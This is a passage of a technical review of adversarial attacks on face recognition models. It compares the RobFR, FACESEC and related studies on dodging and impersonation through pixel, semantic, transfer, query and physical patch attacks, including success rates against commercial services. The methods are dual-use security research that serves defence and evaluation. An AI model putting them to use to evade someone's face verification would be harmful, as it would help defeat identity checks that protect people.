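These gaps, 0.37 and 0.17 levels, are as large as most of the differences between losses. No two of the other four losses differ by as much as 0.37 levels in dodging, and only softmax and CosFace differ by more than 0.17 in impersonation. ArcFace and CosFace are 0.06 levels apart in dodging and 0.16 in impersonation, so RobFR provides no good evidence that either is more robust.

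The size of the gap depends partly on the attack, and stronger attacks narrow it but don't eliminate it. Under ℓ2, the AM-Softmax model's dodging median is 29% below the CosFace model's with FGSM, 15% with BIM and 13% with C&W.

The threshold is a squared distance of 1.083 (62.7 degrees) for AM-Softmax and 1.552 (77.1 degrees) for CosFace. This difference could explain the gap in dodging, since a dodger has to turn the embedding 14 degrees less to cross AM-Softmax's stricter threshold. But a stricter threshold should make impersonation harder. If the two models computed the same embeddings and different people's embeddings started at 90 degrees to each other, an impersonator would have to turn the embedding 27 degrees against AM-Softmax and 13 degrees against CosFace. The AM-Softmax median would then be about 2.3 levels, but the measured median is 0.92.

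The embeddings must therefore differ. The AM-Softmax model may be far more sensitive, at about 30 degrees per level compared with 12 for CosFace, or it may place different people's faces closer together to begin with. If its sensitivity matched CosFace's, a starting angle of about 74 degrees would explain the result. Measuring the angles between unaltered pairs would help to decide between these explanations without requiring an attack.

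The scale s is a plausible cause of the difference, if Yang and colleagues kept the original papers' values of 30 for AM-Softmax and 64 for CosFace. For an image 30 degrees from its class centre, with 10,573 identities and the other centres perpendicular, the loss is about 0.002 at a scale of 30 and practically zero at 64. The smaller scale therefore pulls images together for longer, which would fit the stricter threshold but doesn't obviously explain why impersonation is easier.

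The AM-Softmax model's training run may also have gone less well. The model makes about 48 errors on the 6,000 clean LFW pairs, compared with about 18 for the CosFace model.

*Unifying Margin Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (2023) points out that differences in training setup also obscure what each new loss contributes to clean accuracy. In a comparison designed to be fair, it finds CosFace, ArcFace and a multiplicative margin "fundamentally alike", although some are harder to train than others. This gives little reason to expect a large difference in their robustness to attack, though it doesn't show that they are equally robust.

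The two ArcFace models in RobFR provide a second, looser control. One is a public model that uses IR-SE50, a close relative of IResNet50, and Yang and colleagues trained the other. Their thresholds are within half a degree of each other. The public model's dodging median is 1.53 levels, and the other's is 1.72. This difference is three times the gap between ArcFace and CosFace on IResNet50.

The choice of test pairs probably adds less uncertainty, since with 3,000 pairs it should move a median by only a few hundredths of a level. To measure the effect of the loss properly, a researcher would have to train several models with each loss, changing only the random seed, and compare the variation within each loss with the variation between losses.

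### Are larger networks safer?

Yang and colleagues also report that models with more parameters are more robust, and recommend a suitable larger network. In the CosFace series, the two networks with more than 40 million parameters do resist both attacks better than the five with fewer than 4 million.

Among the five small networks, however, the larger ones aren't more robust. MobileFaceNet has 1.2 million parameters and MobileNet has 3.75 million, but MobileFaceNet's medians are 18% higher for dodging and 13% higher for impersonation. For dodging, the ranking of the five is almost the reverse of their order by size, with a rank correlation of −0.9. With only five networks, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so it doesn't show that smaller networks are safer.

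MobileFaceNet was designed for face verification on mobile devices, whereas MobileNet and ShuffleNet are general image classification networks. That may be why it does better, but no experiment in RobFR isolates the relevant part of the design. Of the two large networks, IResNet50 has a dodging median 12% higher than ResNet50's, though it has only 8% more parameters.

The paper's claim that IResNet models are more robust than lightweight ones "under all white-box settings" is too strong. Attacks on the AM-Softmax model with an IResNet50 backbone need 1.41 levels for dodging and 0.92 for impersonation, slightly less than the 1.44 and 0.94 needed against MobileFaceNet. The IResNet50 model has 36 times as many parameters as MobileFaceNet and, if MobileFaceNet is correctly labeled as CosFace, the same loss formula. SphereFace, one of the public models, has 28.1 million parameters but the lowest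 dodging median of all 15.

Among the eleven models that Yang and colleagues trained, robustness tracks clean accuracy more closely than size. The five models with an accuracy of at least 99.6% all have sums of 2.64 or more, while the other six, including the large AM-Softmax model, have sums of 2.38 or less. A more accurate model usually leaves a wider angle between matching and non-matching pairs, so the attacker has to shift the embedding further. Larger networks may therefore be more robust here because they recognise faces better, not because size itself makes them less sensitive.

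Yang and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness among their face models. They contrast this with earlier work on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, where more accurate models tended to be less robust. Their finding covers only face models with standard training, all between 98.2% and 99.7% accurate.

In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues test the effect of network size more cleanly by comparing three IResNet models that differ only in depth.

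### Attacks that change the face instead of the pixels

An attack can also change a person's pose, age or glasses. Such semantic attacks may change many pixels by large amounts, as long as the result is still a believable photograph of the same person. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) used one to compare an ArcFace model with two FaceNet models in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*.

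They worked with StyleGAN, a generator that turns a vector of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face. An existing method, InterFaceGAN, supplied five directions in which moving the latent code changes pose, age, gender, smile or glasses. The attacker may combine these changes within the limit

Σ_i (δ_i / ε_i)² ≤ 1

where δ_i is the step in direction i and ε_i is the largest step allowed in that direction alone. Pérez and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for pose, age and glasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile, after judging by eye how far each could change before the person looked different. A step of 0.3 towards glasses uses 36% of this budget, which leaves room for a change in pose of up to 0.4.

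The researchers generated 100,000 faces, each representing a different person, and attacked 5,000 of them. They ran ten steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, calculating gradients through both the generator and the recognition model. An attack succeeded if the model matched the altered face to someone else in the gallery. This closed search has no threshold, so it avoids the problem that complicates RobFR's comparison of losses.

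The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked faces that the model still matched to the right person.

| Model | Standard budget | Glasses only | Quarter of the budget | Eight times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | 95.6% | 98.3% | 4.1% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | 88.7% | 95.4% | 12.6% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% | 86.2% | 93.3% | 7.3% |

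ArcFace does best at the standard budget and below. With 5,000 attacks, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the three models do differ. At eight times the standard budget, ArcFace comes last, although changes that large may well turn the face into a different person's.

The experiment can't show that the ArcFace loss caused the lead, because the ArcFace and FaceNet models also differ in backbone and training data. The two FaceNet models share a design, but the one trained on CASIA-WebFace scores 5.9 points higher, which gives an idea of how much the training data could contribute. ArcFace leads that model by 8.0 points.

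Neither the public ArcFace model nor the public FaceNet model is more robust to both types of pixel attack in RobFR. Dodging requires a larger change against ArcFace (1.53 levels) than against FaceNet (1.17), but impersonation requires a smaller one (1.20 compared with 1.31).

Glasses were the most effective single change against all three models. Changing only the smile or gender fooled ArcFace on at most 0.1% of faces and the FaceNet models on at most 1.4%. Pérez and colleagues suggest that operators could store photographs of each person with and without glasses, or ask people to take their glasses off.

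The accuracy figures also depend on the size of the gallery and the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 people in the gallery to around 70% with a million. In a separate tuning experiment with ten PGD steps, ArcFace's robust accuracy was 94.1% with one starting point, 84.5% with ten and 83.4% with twenty. It was still falling slightly at twenty, so a more thorough attack would probably give somewhat lower figures.

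Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. FAB ranked the three models in the same order, but it was a poor search method for this problem. Within the standard budget, it found only 3 successful attacks on ArcFace, compared with 753 for PGD.

They also tried to prove robustness with randomised smoothing. This method adds random changes to the latent code many times and averages the model's predictions. If the averaged probability is p_A for the top identity and at most p_B for any other, the smoothed model's decision can't change as long as

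√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Σ describes the spread of the random changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On 500 faces, few of the resulting guarantees covered the whole budget. Pérez and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks can fool the models, but this doesn't follow. A small guaranteed radius shows only that the method couldn't prove robustness any further out, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original.

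The generated faces are another limitation. Some had visible flaws, especially children's faces and extreme poses, and the directions for the five attributes partly overlap. Each person also had only one image, so the model compared each altered face with the picture it came from. A real system would normally compare it with a different photograph of the same person, which makes errors more likely.

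*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems. Its attack, BoundStyle, starts from a real photograph and lowers its similarity to a second photograph of the same person. It can move the latent code in any direction within a fixed distance. The paper tests seven models, including a vision transformer and two MobileFaceNets trained with different margin losses, ArcFace and MagFace. The test sets contain 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, so the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 7 or 8 percentage points, too wide to detect small differences between losses.

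Shapira and colleagues also found that some supposedly semantic attacks work partly through pixel noise. DiffPrivate, which edits faces with a diffusion model, succeeded much less often after JPEG compression, and frequency analysis of its images also pointed to hidden pixel changes. BoundStyle showed no clear sign of this. A model could therefore score well against DiffPrivate because it resists pixel noise, even if a change of pose or age would still fool it.

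## Comparing models when the attacker must work from another model

Whether a transfer attack succeeds depends on both the surrogate and the target, so transfer results are harder to interpret than white-box results.

### Why a perturbation carries over

The linear estimate of the minimum perturbation extends to transfer attacks. The attacker moves each pixel value by ε, up or down according to the surrogate's gradient. On the target, some of these changes turn the embedding the right way and others turn it back. Let s_i be the sign of the change to pixel value i, and φ the angle between the two embeddings on the target. The agreement between the models is

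a = Σ_i s_i · (∂φ/∂x_i) / Σ_i |∂φ/∂x_i|

It is 1 if the surrogate and the target are the same model and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For dodging, the perturbation turns the target's embedding by about ε·a·S, where S is the target's sensitivity, so

minimum perturbation for a transfer attack ≈ |τ − φ| / (a·S)

The gap |τ − φ| and the sensitivity S depend only on the target and the photographs, but the agreement a depends on the pair of models.

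When the budget is large, a transfer attack can succeed even if the surrogate agrees only slightly with the target. In the earlier example, the attacker had to turn the embedding 34 degrees. A white-box attack turned it 20 degrees per level, so it needed 1.7 levels. With a budget of 8 levels, a transfer attack succeeds if the agreement is at least 34 / (8 × 20) = 0.21. If all pixel values matter equally, the surrogate has to give the right sign for 61% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Two networks that learned the same task from similar photographs may well agree that often.

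An attack can also fit the surrogate too closely. With each step, an iterative attack adapts further to details of the surrogate's gradient that the target doesn't share. This is why BIM works well in white-box tests but transfers poorly. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* proposes matching the victim's features at several layers of the surrogate, so that the attack relies less on the quirks of any one layer.

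### RobFR's transfer tests

Yang and colleagues used each standard model as the surrogate for attacking the other 14. They ran the iterative attacks for 100 steps with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8 levels.

Lightweight backbones such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were the easiest to fool. The mix of surrogates doesn't obviously explain this, because four surrogates had the same backbone as each IResNet50 target and none had the same backbone as a lightweight target. In the white-box tests, the lightweight models could also mostly be fooled with smaller perturbations, so an attack on them needs less agreement between surrogate and target.

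Models with similar backbones were vulnerable to each other's altered images, and images computed on IResNet50 models transferred best overall. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because many of the other networks build on the same residual unit. Altered images also transferred well among the additive-margin models (AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace), which they attribute to the models' similar losses.

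FaceNet was the worst surrogate. It combines a triplet loss with an Inception-ResNet backbone, so the test cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the backbone. The models also take inputs of different sizes, and resizing alone can weaken a perturbation.

Yang and colleagues suggest that unusual backbones and training objectives could limit how well attacks transfer. This would protect an operator only until attackers obtained a similar surrogate model. In the white-box tests, FaceNet was easier to dodge than most of the other models.

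### Landmark-guided cutout and two commercial services

Yang and colleagues noticed that face models rely on different parts of the face, which makes transfer harder. At each step, their landmark-guided cutout (LGC) attack picks four landmarks at random, blacks out a small square around each, and calculates the gradient on what remains, so that the perturbation depends less on any single region. LGC transferred better than an attack that blacked out one randomly placed square of the same total area, but it transferred less well when the squares were too large or too numerous. LGC combined with MIM was the strongest transfer attack in RobFR's main comparison.

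They also used LGC against two commercial services, generating the attack images on the public ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace models. On Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attacks and 65.0% of impersonation attacks succeeded. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but Yang and colleagues still did not consider it reliable for security.

These results date from 2020 and 2021, and the companies may have changed their models since. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each service its highest accuracy on LFW, but a bank would probably use a stricter one. Tencent's better result may mean that its model was more robust, or only that it was less similar to the four surrogates.

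### How the surrogate can reverse a ranking

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2022) reports success rates for every pairing of four models: FaceNet, the small MobileFace, and two larger networks, IRSE50 and IR152. The impersonation attacks used 1,000 LFW pairs, an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, and thresholds set at a FAR of 0.1%. The table shows the results for FIM, a basic iterative attack on the embedding.

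| Surrogate | Target: FaceNet | Target: MobileFace | Target: IRSE50 | Target: IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% (white-box) | 4.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| MobileFace | 6.7% | 100% (white-box) | 65.4% | 4.4% |
| IRSE50 | 12.7% | 74.4% | 100% (white-box) | 27.3% |
| IR152 | 8.8% | 5.2% | 28.8% | 100% (white-box) |

MobileFace appears to be the most robust of the other three models when the surrogate is IR152, with 5.2% of attacks on it succeeding, but the least robust when the surrogate is IRSE50, with 74.4% succeeding. White-box attacks succeed every time, so MobileFace only looks robust when the surrogate is unlike it.

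Swapping the surrogate and the target changes the success rate by at most 9 percentage points, but the rates for different pairs range from 4.4% to 74.4%. In this experiment, the success rate therefore depends much more on how similar the two models are than on which one is the target. The results also limit how widely RobFR's finding about lightweight networks applies, because MobileFace is the hardest target for attacks from both FaceNet and IR152.

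The type of backbone doesn't explain which pairs are similar. IRSE50 and IR152 are both large residual networks, yet attacks from IRSE50 work far better on the small MobileFace than on IR152. Shared training data or settings might be the reason, but Zhou and colleagues don't describe how the four models were trained. In FACESEC, by contrast, knowing the target's architecture helped attackers more than knowing its training data.

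Stronger attacks raise success rates, but the results still depend heavily on the surrogate. Zhou and colleagues' method, BPFA, alters the surrogate's internal features at every step to counter the attack, so the perturbation has to succeed on a slightly different model each time. Combined with several older techniques, it raised success on MobileFace to 29.6% with IR152 as the surrogate and 99.1% with IRSE50. The basic attack showed a similar gap on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, with success rates of 11.3% using IR152 and 76.2% using IRSE50.

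### Varied surrogates and ensembles

A tester can guard against this mistake by using several surrogates, including at least one that is very similar to each target. The most similar surrogate is the target retrained with the same data and settings but a different random seed. The report should give the rate for every pair and the highest rate for each target, because an average depends on which surrogates the tester chose. It should also give each target's white-box minimum perturbation, because a model that resists transfer attacks but has an ordinary white-box result is probably just unlike the surrogates.

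An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. For impersonation, the attacker solves

minimise Σ_k w_k · D_k(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where D_k is the squared distance on surrogate k and w_k is its weight. A perturbation that works on all the surrogates is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Adding a vision transformer to a group of convolutional networks would make the ensemble more varied.

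*Adv-TGD* (2026) tests an attack that alters faces with a diffusion model. It uses the same four models as the 2022 experiment, with three as surrogates and the fourth as the target. This is a sensible way to test an attack, but it compares targets unevenly because each one faces a different ensemble. When MobileFace is the target, the ensemble contains IRSE50, from which 74.4% of basic attacks transferred to it in 2022. No single surrogate in that experiment reached more than 12.7% on FaceNet. A fairer comparison would use the same outside models against every target, or give each target an equally similar surrogate.

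*Adv-TGD* also reports how often the target models accepted unaltered images as the victim. On FFHQ, another set of high-quality portraits, the rate was 2.1% to 4.9%. On CelebA-HQ, it was 0.8% for FaceNet but 13.6% for MobileFace. If an attack succeeded on 20% of the CelebA-HQ images against MobileFace, most of those successes could be images that MobileFace would have accepted unaltered.

### Newer attacks and RobFR's results

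Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, showed how much an attacker can gain from a single backbone. In their attack, DPA, the attacker trains an already trained MobileFace model further on a public face dataset and trains a second MobileFace from random weights. The attacker then combines the original model with versions saved during both runs into an ensemble. Like BPFA, DPA alters the internal features of each version at every step.

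The table gives impersonation success rates on LFW with MobileFace as the surrogate, a budget of 10 levels and a FAR of 0.1%. All the target models had standard training.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM, one surrogate | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| DI, random image transformations | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| BPFA | 15.8% | 95.5% | 17.8% |
| Ensemble of the original and the two finished versions | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
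| The same with versions saved during training | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| DPA, complete | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

DPA raises the attack success rate on FaceNet from 7.5% to 90.8%, although all its surrogates have the same MobileFace backbone. FaceNet and IR152 therefore seemed safe from MobileFace attacks largely because the attacks were weak. DPA also works on adversarially trained targets, though less often.

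These rates can't be compared directly with RobFR's because the budget, thresholds and models differ. However, the two sets of results can be linked through DI, which Yang and colleagues also tested, both alone and combined with LGC. Under identical conditions, DPA succeeds 3.7 times as often as DI on IR152 and 2.8 times as often on FaceNet. RobFR's transfer rates are therefore best read as what attackers could achieve in 2020 and 2021, and a low rate is not evidence that a model would withstand a newer attack.

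A new test should also include an older attack for reference, because success rates vary between papers even when the conditions look the same. With MobileFace as the surrogate and IRSE50 as the target, FIM succeeded on 65.4% of LFW pairs in the 2022 paper and 73.4% in the 2024 paper. The 2022 paper allowed up to 1,500 steps and the 2024 paper up to 200, but other settings may have differed too.

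Basic attacks still transfer poorly. In 2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reported that PGD succeeded far less often in transfer attacks than in white-box attacks at every budget it tested. It also argues against training a surrogate to imitate a commercial service, because this would take too many queries.

### Impersonating someone without dodging

An altered image can match the victim and still match the attacker. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that this is common in transfer attacks. They computed impersonation images with DI on MobileFace, using LFW, a budget of 10 levels and a FAR of 0.1%. On average, 25.6% of the images matched the victim on the other models. But only 2.2% stopped matching the attacker on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet, compared with 99.2% on MobileFace itself.

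The difference comes from the angles between embeddings. Suppose the attacker and the victim start 90 degrees apart and the threshold is 75 degrees. Turning the embedding 15 degrees towards the victim is enough for impersonation, but the image is still only 15 degrees from the attacker's own photograph, so it matches the attacker too. A white-box attack usually turns the embedding much further and achieves both goals, whereas a transfer attack often turns it only part of the way.

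Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the smallest pixel changes from the perturbation and used those positions for changes that favour dodging. This raised the dodging rates to 7.3% on IR152 and 36.4% on FaceNet without reducing impersonation success.

A model with low dodging rates on images designed to impersonate may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for dodging. The 2022 paper also tested such attacks on LFW, with FaceNet as the surrogate, a budget of 10 levels and a looser FAR of 1%. The strongest attack succeeded on 51.6% of images against MobileFace, 40.1% against IRSE50 and 57.1% against IR152. IRSE50 was the hardest of the three to dodge but the easiest to impersonate someone on, at 52.5% with the same surrogate and method.

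### Attacking through queries

A query attack needs no surrogate model. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes one that needs only the system's yes-or-no answer. It starts with an image that already succeeds, either random noise for dodging or the victim's photograph for impersonation, and gradually moves it towards the attacker's own photograph.

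Each query tests one random change plus a small step towards the attacker's photograph. If the new image still succeeds and is closer to that photograph, the attack keeps it. Over time, the attack concentrates on the pixels and directions that have worked. To reduce the number of values it must search, it chooses each change on a 45 by 45 grid and enlarges it to the full 112 by 112 crop.

Dong and colleagues attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace models, using 500 LFW pairs for dodging and 500 for impersonation. All three models classified every pair correctly before the attack. The paper reports the average squared change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the square root of that figure multiplied by 255, which is the root-mean-square change in pixel levels.

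| Goal | Model | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | SphereFace | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Dodging | CosFace | 10.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Dodging | ArcFace | 13.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| Impersonation | SphereFace | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| Impersonation | CosFace | 6.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Impersonation | ArcFace | 12.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.88 |

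ArcFace requires the largest change at every query count, except that it ties with SphereFace at the last one for impersonation. Its lead shrinks as the attacker sends more queries. Impersonation takes 1.9 times as large a change on ArcFace as on CosFace after 1,000 queries, and 1.5 times after 100,000. The lead is only weak evidence that the loss function makes ArcFace more robust, because Dong and colleagues don't report the backbones or thresholds.

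Limiting queries helps a defender only if the limit is low. The changes an attack needs are still large after 1,000 queries but are below 2 levels after 10,000. The benefit also depends on the attack. At 5,000 queries, the best earlier attack needed a change of about 14 levels to dodge CosFace, compared with 2.4 for the new one.

Impersonation was harder when the system searched a gallery of 500 people. After 100,000 queries, impersonation required image changes about 40% to 70% larger than in verification. The gallery included the attacker, so the altered image had to be closer to the victim's photograph than to the attacker's own.

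In their supplementary material, Dong, Su and colleagues found that starting from a different photograph of the victim gave nearly the same results as starting from the exact reference photograph. They also attacked CosFace with white-box PGD, which needed slightly larger changes than the query-based attack did with 100,000 queries (1.05 levels against 0.85 for dodging, and 0.72 against 0.59 for impersonation). PGD had therefore not found the smallest possible change, because an attacker with the weights can always do at least as well as one without them.

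Dong and colleagues also tried impersonation on Tencent's face verification service, with ten LFW pairs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The average change was about 13 levels, at least eight times as large as on the three research models. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers set the acceptance threshold themselves, at a similarity score of 90. The attack ignored the similarity scores that the service returned, and an attacker who used them might have needed a smaller change.

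Attackers can combine queries with transfer. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) uses queries to an ArcFace model to design a patch for the face, then tries the same patch on FaceNet. An attacker could therefore use a system that allows many queries to prepare an attack on one that doesn't.

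## Testing against adversarial glasses, stickers and masks

The attacks described so far mostly change a whole face crop by a few levels per pixel. An attacker in front of a camera can instead change a small area as much as they like, for example by wearing printed glasses, stickers or a patterned face mask. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on such attacks, published between 2016 and 2024.

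### Large changes in a small region

Wang and colleagues write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p

where x is the original photograph, p is the attacker's pattern, and M is 1 inside the region that the attacker may change and 0 everywhere else. Inside the region, the pattern can take any colour.

The linear estimate of the minimum perturbation suggests why changing a small region can be enough. In the earlier example, a dodger had to turn the embedding 34 degrees, and changing the whole crop by one level turned it 20 degrees. Glasses frames covering 6.5% of the crop would turn it 1.3 degrees per level if all pixels mattered equally, so the attacker would need about 26 levels. A change that large is easily visible, but it uses only a tenth of the available range. The figure is a rough guide because the linear estimate is unreliable for changes this large.

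Researchers usually test adversarial glasses, stickers and masks by pasting them into digital photographs before printing anything. This is much faster and lets them test every model on the same images. It also favours the attacker, because a printed pattern has to work despite inaccurate colours, changing light and head movements. Tong and colleagues therefore treat a model's resistance to the digital version as a lower bound on its resistance to the physical one, though the bound holds only if the digital search is thorough.

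Yang and colleagues left these attacks out of RobFR because the results depend on the position, shape and scale of the patch on each face, which makes a fair comparison difficult. In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues use the same regions for every aligned photograph.

### How FACESEC works

FACESEC describes an attack along four dimensions:

- the type of perturbation
- the attacker's knowledge of the target's architecture and training data
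- the goal, either dodging or impersonation
- the attacker's capability, meaning whether each photograph gets its own pattern or many photographs share one

It includes four attacks. PGD can change every pixel in the image by up to 8 levels. The glasses attack changes only the frames, and the sticker attack changes patches on the cheeks and forehead that cover about 20% of the image. The mask attack colours a grid of 16 by 8 blocks, because cloth cannot reproduce finer detail.

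The five systems are VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Tong and colleagues tested each in two forms. The open-set form compares embeddings, using a threshold set at a FAR of 0.1%. The closed-set form is a classifier for 100 people, built by adding a 100-output layer to the existing network and retraining it with a softmax loss on 150 photographs of each person.

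Both forms use 100 test photographs, one per person, so the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the target

When the attacker had full knowledge of a closed-set system, dodging succeeded on 94% to 100% of photographs for every combination of system and attack. The systems differed only when the attacker knew less. An attacker who did not know the architecture used an ensemble of the other four networks as the surrogate. An attacker who did not know the training data used different photographs of the same 100 people.

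The first figure in each cell is the dodging success rate for an attacker who knows neither, and the second is for one who knows only the architecture.

| Closed-set system | PGD | Glasses | Stickers | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% / 93% | 23% / 70% | 5% / 47% | 26% / 63% |
| FaceNet | 83% / 100% | 13% / 90% | 1% / 92% | 30% / 83% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% / 97% | 6% / 44% | 1% / 37% | 27% / 71% |
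| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% / 81% | 9% / 44% | 0% / 14% | 29% / 67% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% / 86% | 3% / 26% | 4% / 8% | 26% / 54% |

Knowing only the training data helped far less. The success rate of stickers on FaceNet stayed at 1%, and no rate rose by more than 12 percentage points. Tong and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters much more to an attacker than the training data.

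The closed-set results may exaggerate this difference. Each closed-set model started from a publicly available network. If the surrogates started from the same networks, as the description of the training suggests, an attacker who "knew only the architecture" also had the target's initial weights.

An open-set experiment in Tong and colleagues' appendix avoids this problem by using two FaceNet models trained on different datasets. PGD images computed on one model fooled the second in 94% of cases, compared with about 50% between ArcFace models of different depths. This supports the conclusion for PGD. But stickers transferred poorly even between the two FaceNet models, so the 92% in the closed-set test looks more like an effect of shared weights.

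Impersonation was harder. Without knowledge of the target, attacks with glasses, stickers and masks succeeded on at most 2% of photographs. With full knowledge, sticker attacks succeeded on every photograph against VGGFace and FaceNet, but on 94%, 58% and 50% against the ArcFace models of three different depths.

### One pattern for many faces

A pattern that works for only one person has to be computed again for the next. To find one that N photographs can share, Tong and colleagues solve

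maximise over δ: min { ℓ(S(x_i + M·δ), y_i) for i = 1, …, N }

where S is the system, δ is the shared change, y_i is the person in photograph x_i, and ℓ is the classifier's loss. The attack always works on the photograph that currently resists it best. For open-set systems, the distance between embeddings replaces the loss.

The table shows dodging success when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and uses the same pattern on 20 photographs. The first figure is for the closed-set system and the second is for the open-set one.

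| System | PGD | Glasses | Stickers | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15% / 53% | 23% / 100% | 9% / 100% | 56% / 100% |
| FaceNet | 21% / 2% | 62% / 100% | 61% / 90% | 91% / 98% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 8% / 46% | 8% / 67% | 0% / 99% | 67% / 92% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 5% / 47% | 7% / 62% | 0% / 0% | 72% / 94% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% / 41% | 2% / 65% | 0% / 97% | 67% / 100% |

Two of these results look doubtful. The open-set figure of 0% for stickers on the 50-layer ArcFace model is probably a misprint, because the rate is 100% when ten photographs share a pattern. The 18-layer and 101-layer models also have identical closed-set mask results at all four batch sizes, which may be a copying error.

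In the closed-set test, masks are the only shared pattern that still works well on every system. In the open-set test, glasses and stickers work well too. This is probably because an attacker can dodge an open-set system just by pushing the match score below the threshold, while dodging a closed-set classifier requires making one of the 99 other people score higher than the correct person.

### Is ArcFace more robust?

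Tong and colleagues write that "the ArcFace architecture tends to be more robust than the others". Their closed-set results for glasses and stickers support this. When the attacker knows only the architecture, attacks with glasses succeed on 26% to 44% of photographs against the ArcFace models, compared with 70% against VGGFace and 90% against FaceNet.

By contrast, PGD without knowledge of the target succeeds on 81% to 87% of photographs for the ArcFace models but on only 40% for VGGFace. This comparison is unfair to ArcFace because two of the four surrogates used against each ArcFace model are ArcFace models of other depths, while none of VGGFace's surrogates is closely related to it. The similar surrogates also make ArcFace's resistance to glasses more impressive, since only 3% to 9% of those attacks succeeded.

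In the open-set test, part of the advantage disappears. Shared stickers fool the 18-layer and 101-layer ArcFace models at least as often as they fool FaceNet, though shared glasses still work less well on ArcFace.

None of these results isolates the effect of the ArcFace loss, because the three ArcFace models differ from VGGFace and FaceNet in backbone and training data as well as loss. In the closed-set test, the researchers also retrained all five systems with the same softmax loss, so the ArcFace loss affected only the initial weights.

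The comparison of depths is cleaner, because the three ArcFace models share a loss, a training set and a type of backbone. When the attacker knows only the architecture, stickers succeed 37% of the time against the 18-layer model, 14% against the 50-layer model and 8% against the 101-layer model. With 100 photographs, the first drop is too large to be chance, but the second could be. The success rate of masks falls less, and glasses work less well only against the 101-layer model. PGD shows no steady trend with depth.

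Greater depth may therefore make it harder to transfer a patch from a similar model, but it barely hinders dodging by an attacker who has the model itself. FACESEC has only one model per depth, so some of the differences could come from how each one happened to be trained.

Depth had a different effect in *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021), which computed a face-mask pattern on a 100-layer ArcFace model and tested it on shallower ones. The pattern lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.168 with 50 layers, 0.182 with 34 and 0.282 with 18. The shallowest model resisted best, probably because it was least like the 100-layer surrogate.

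Patterns also transferred between models trained with different losses. A pattern computed on a MagFace model, whose margin loss takes image quality into account, lowered the average similarity to 0.255 on an ArcFace model and 0.20 on a CosFace model with the same backbone. Both values are well below the 0.38 threshold that Zolfi and colleagues used in their physical test.

### Training on rectangular occlusions

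Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) trains a model to identify the right person despite an adversarial rectangle covering about 10% of the image. To make the rectangle, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, slide a grey rectangle over the photograph to find where it raises the loss most, then run PGD on the pixels inside it.

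On a VGGFace classifier for ten people, DOA resisted adversarial glasses far better than adversarial training with small perturbations did. It also remained highly robust when an adversarial patch covered 20% of the image.

Tong and Vorobeychik, two of DOA's three authors, later tested it more widely in FACESEC, which retrained all five closed-set systems with DOA and attacked them with full knowledge of each system. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. The retrained VGGFace model kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers.

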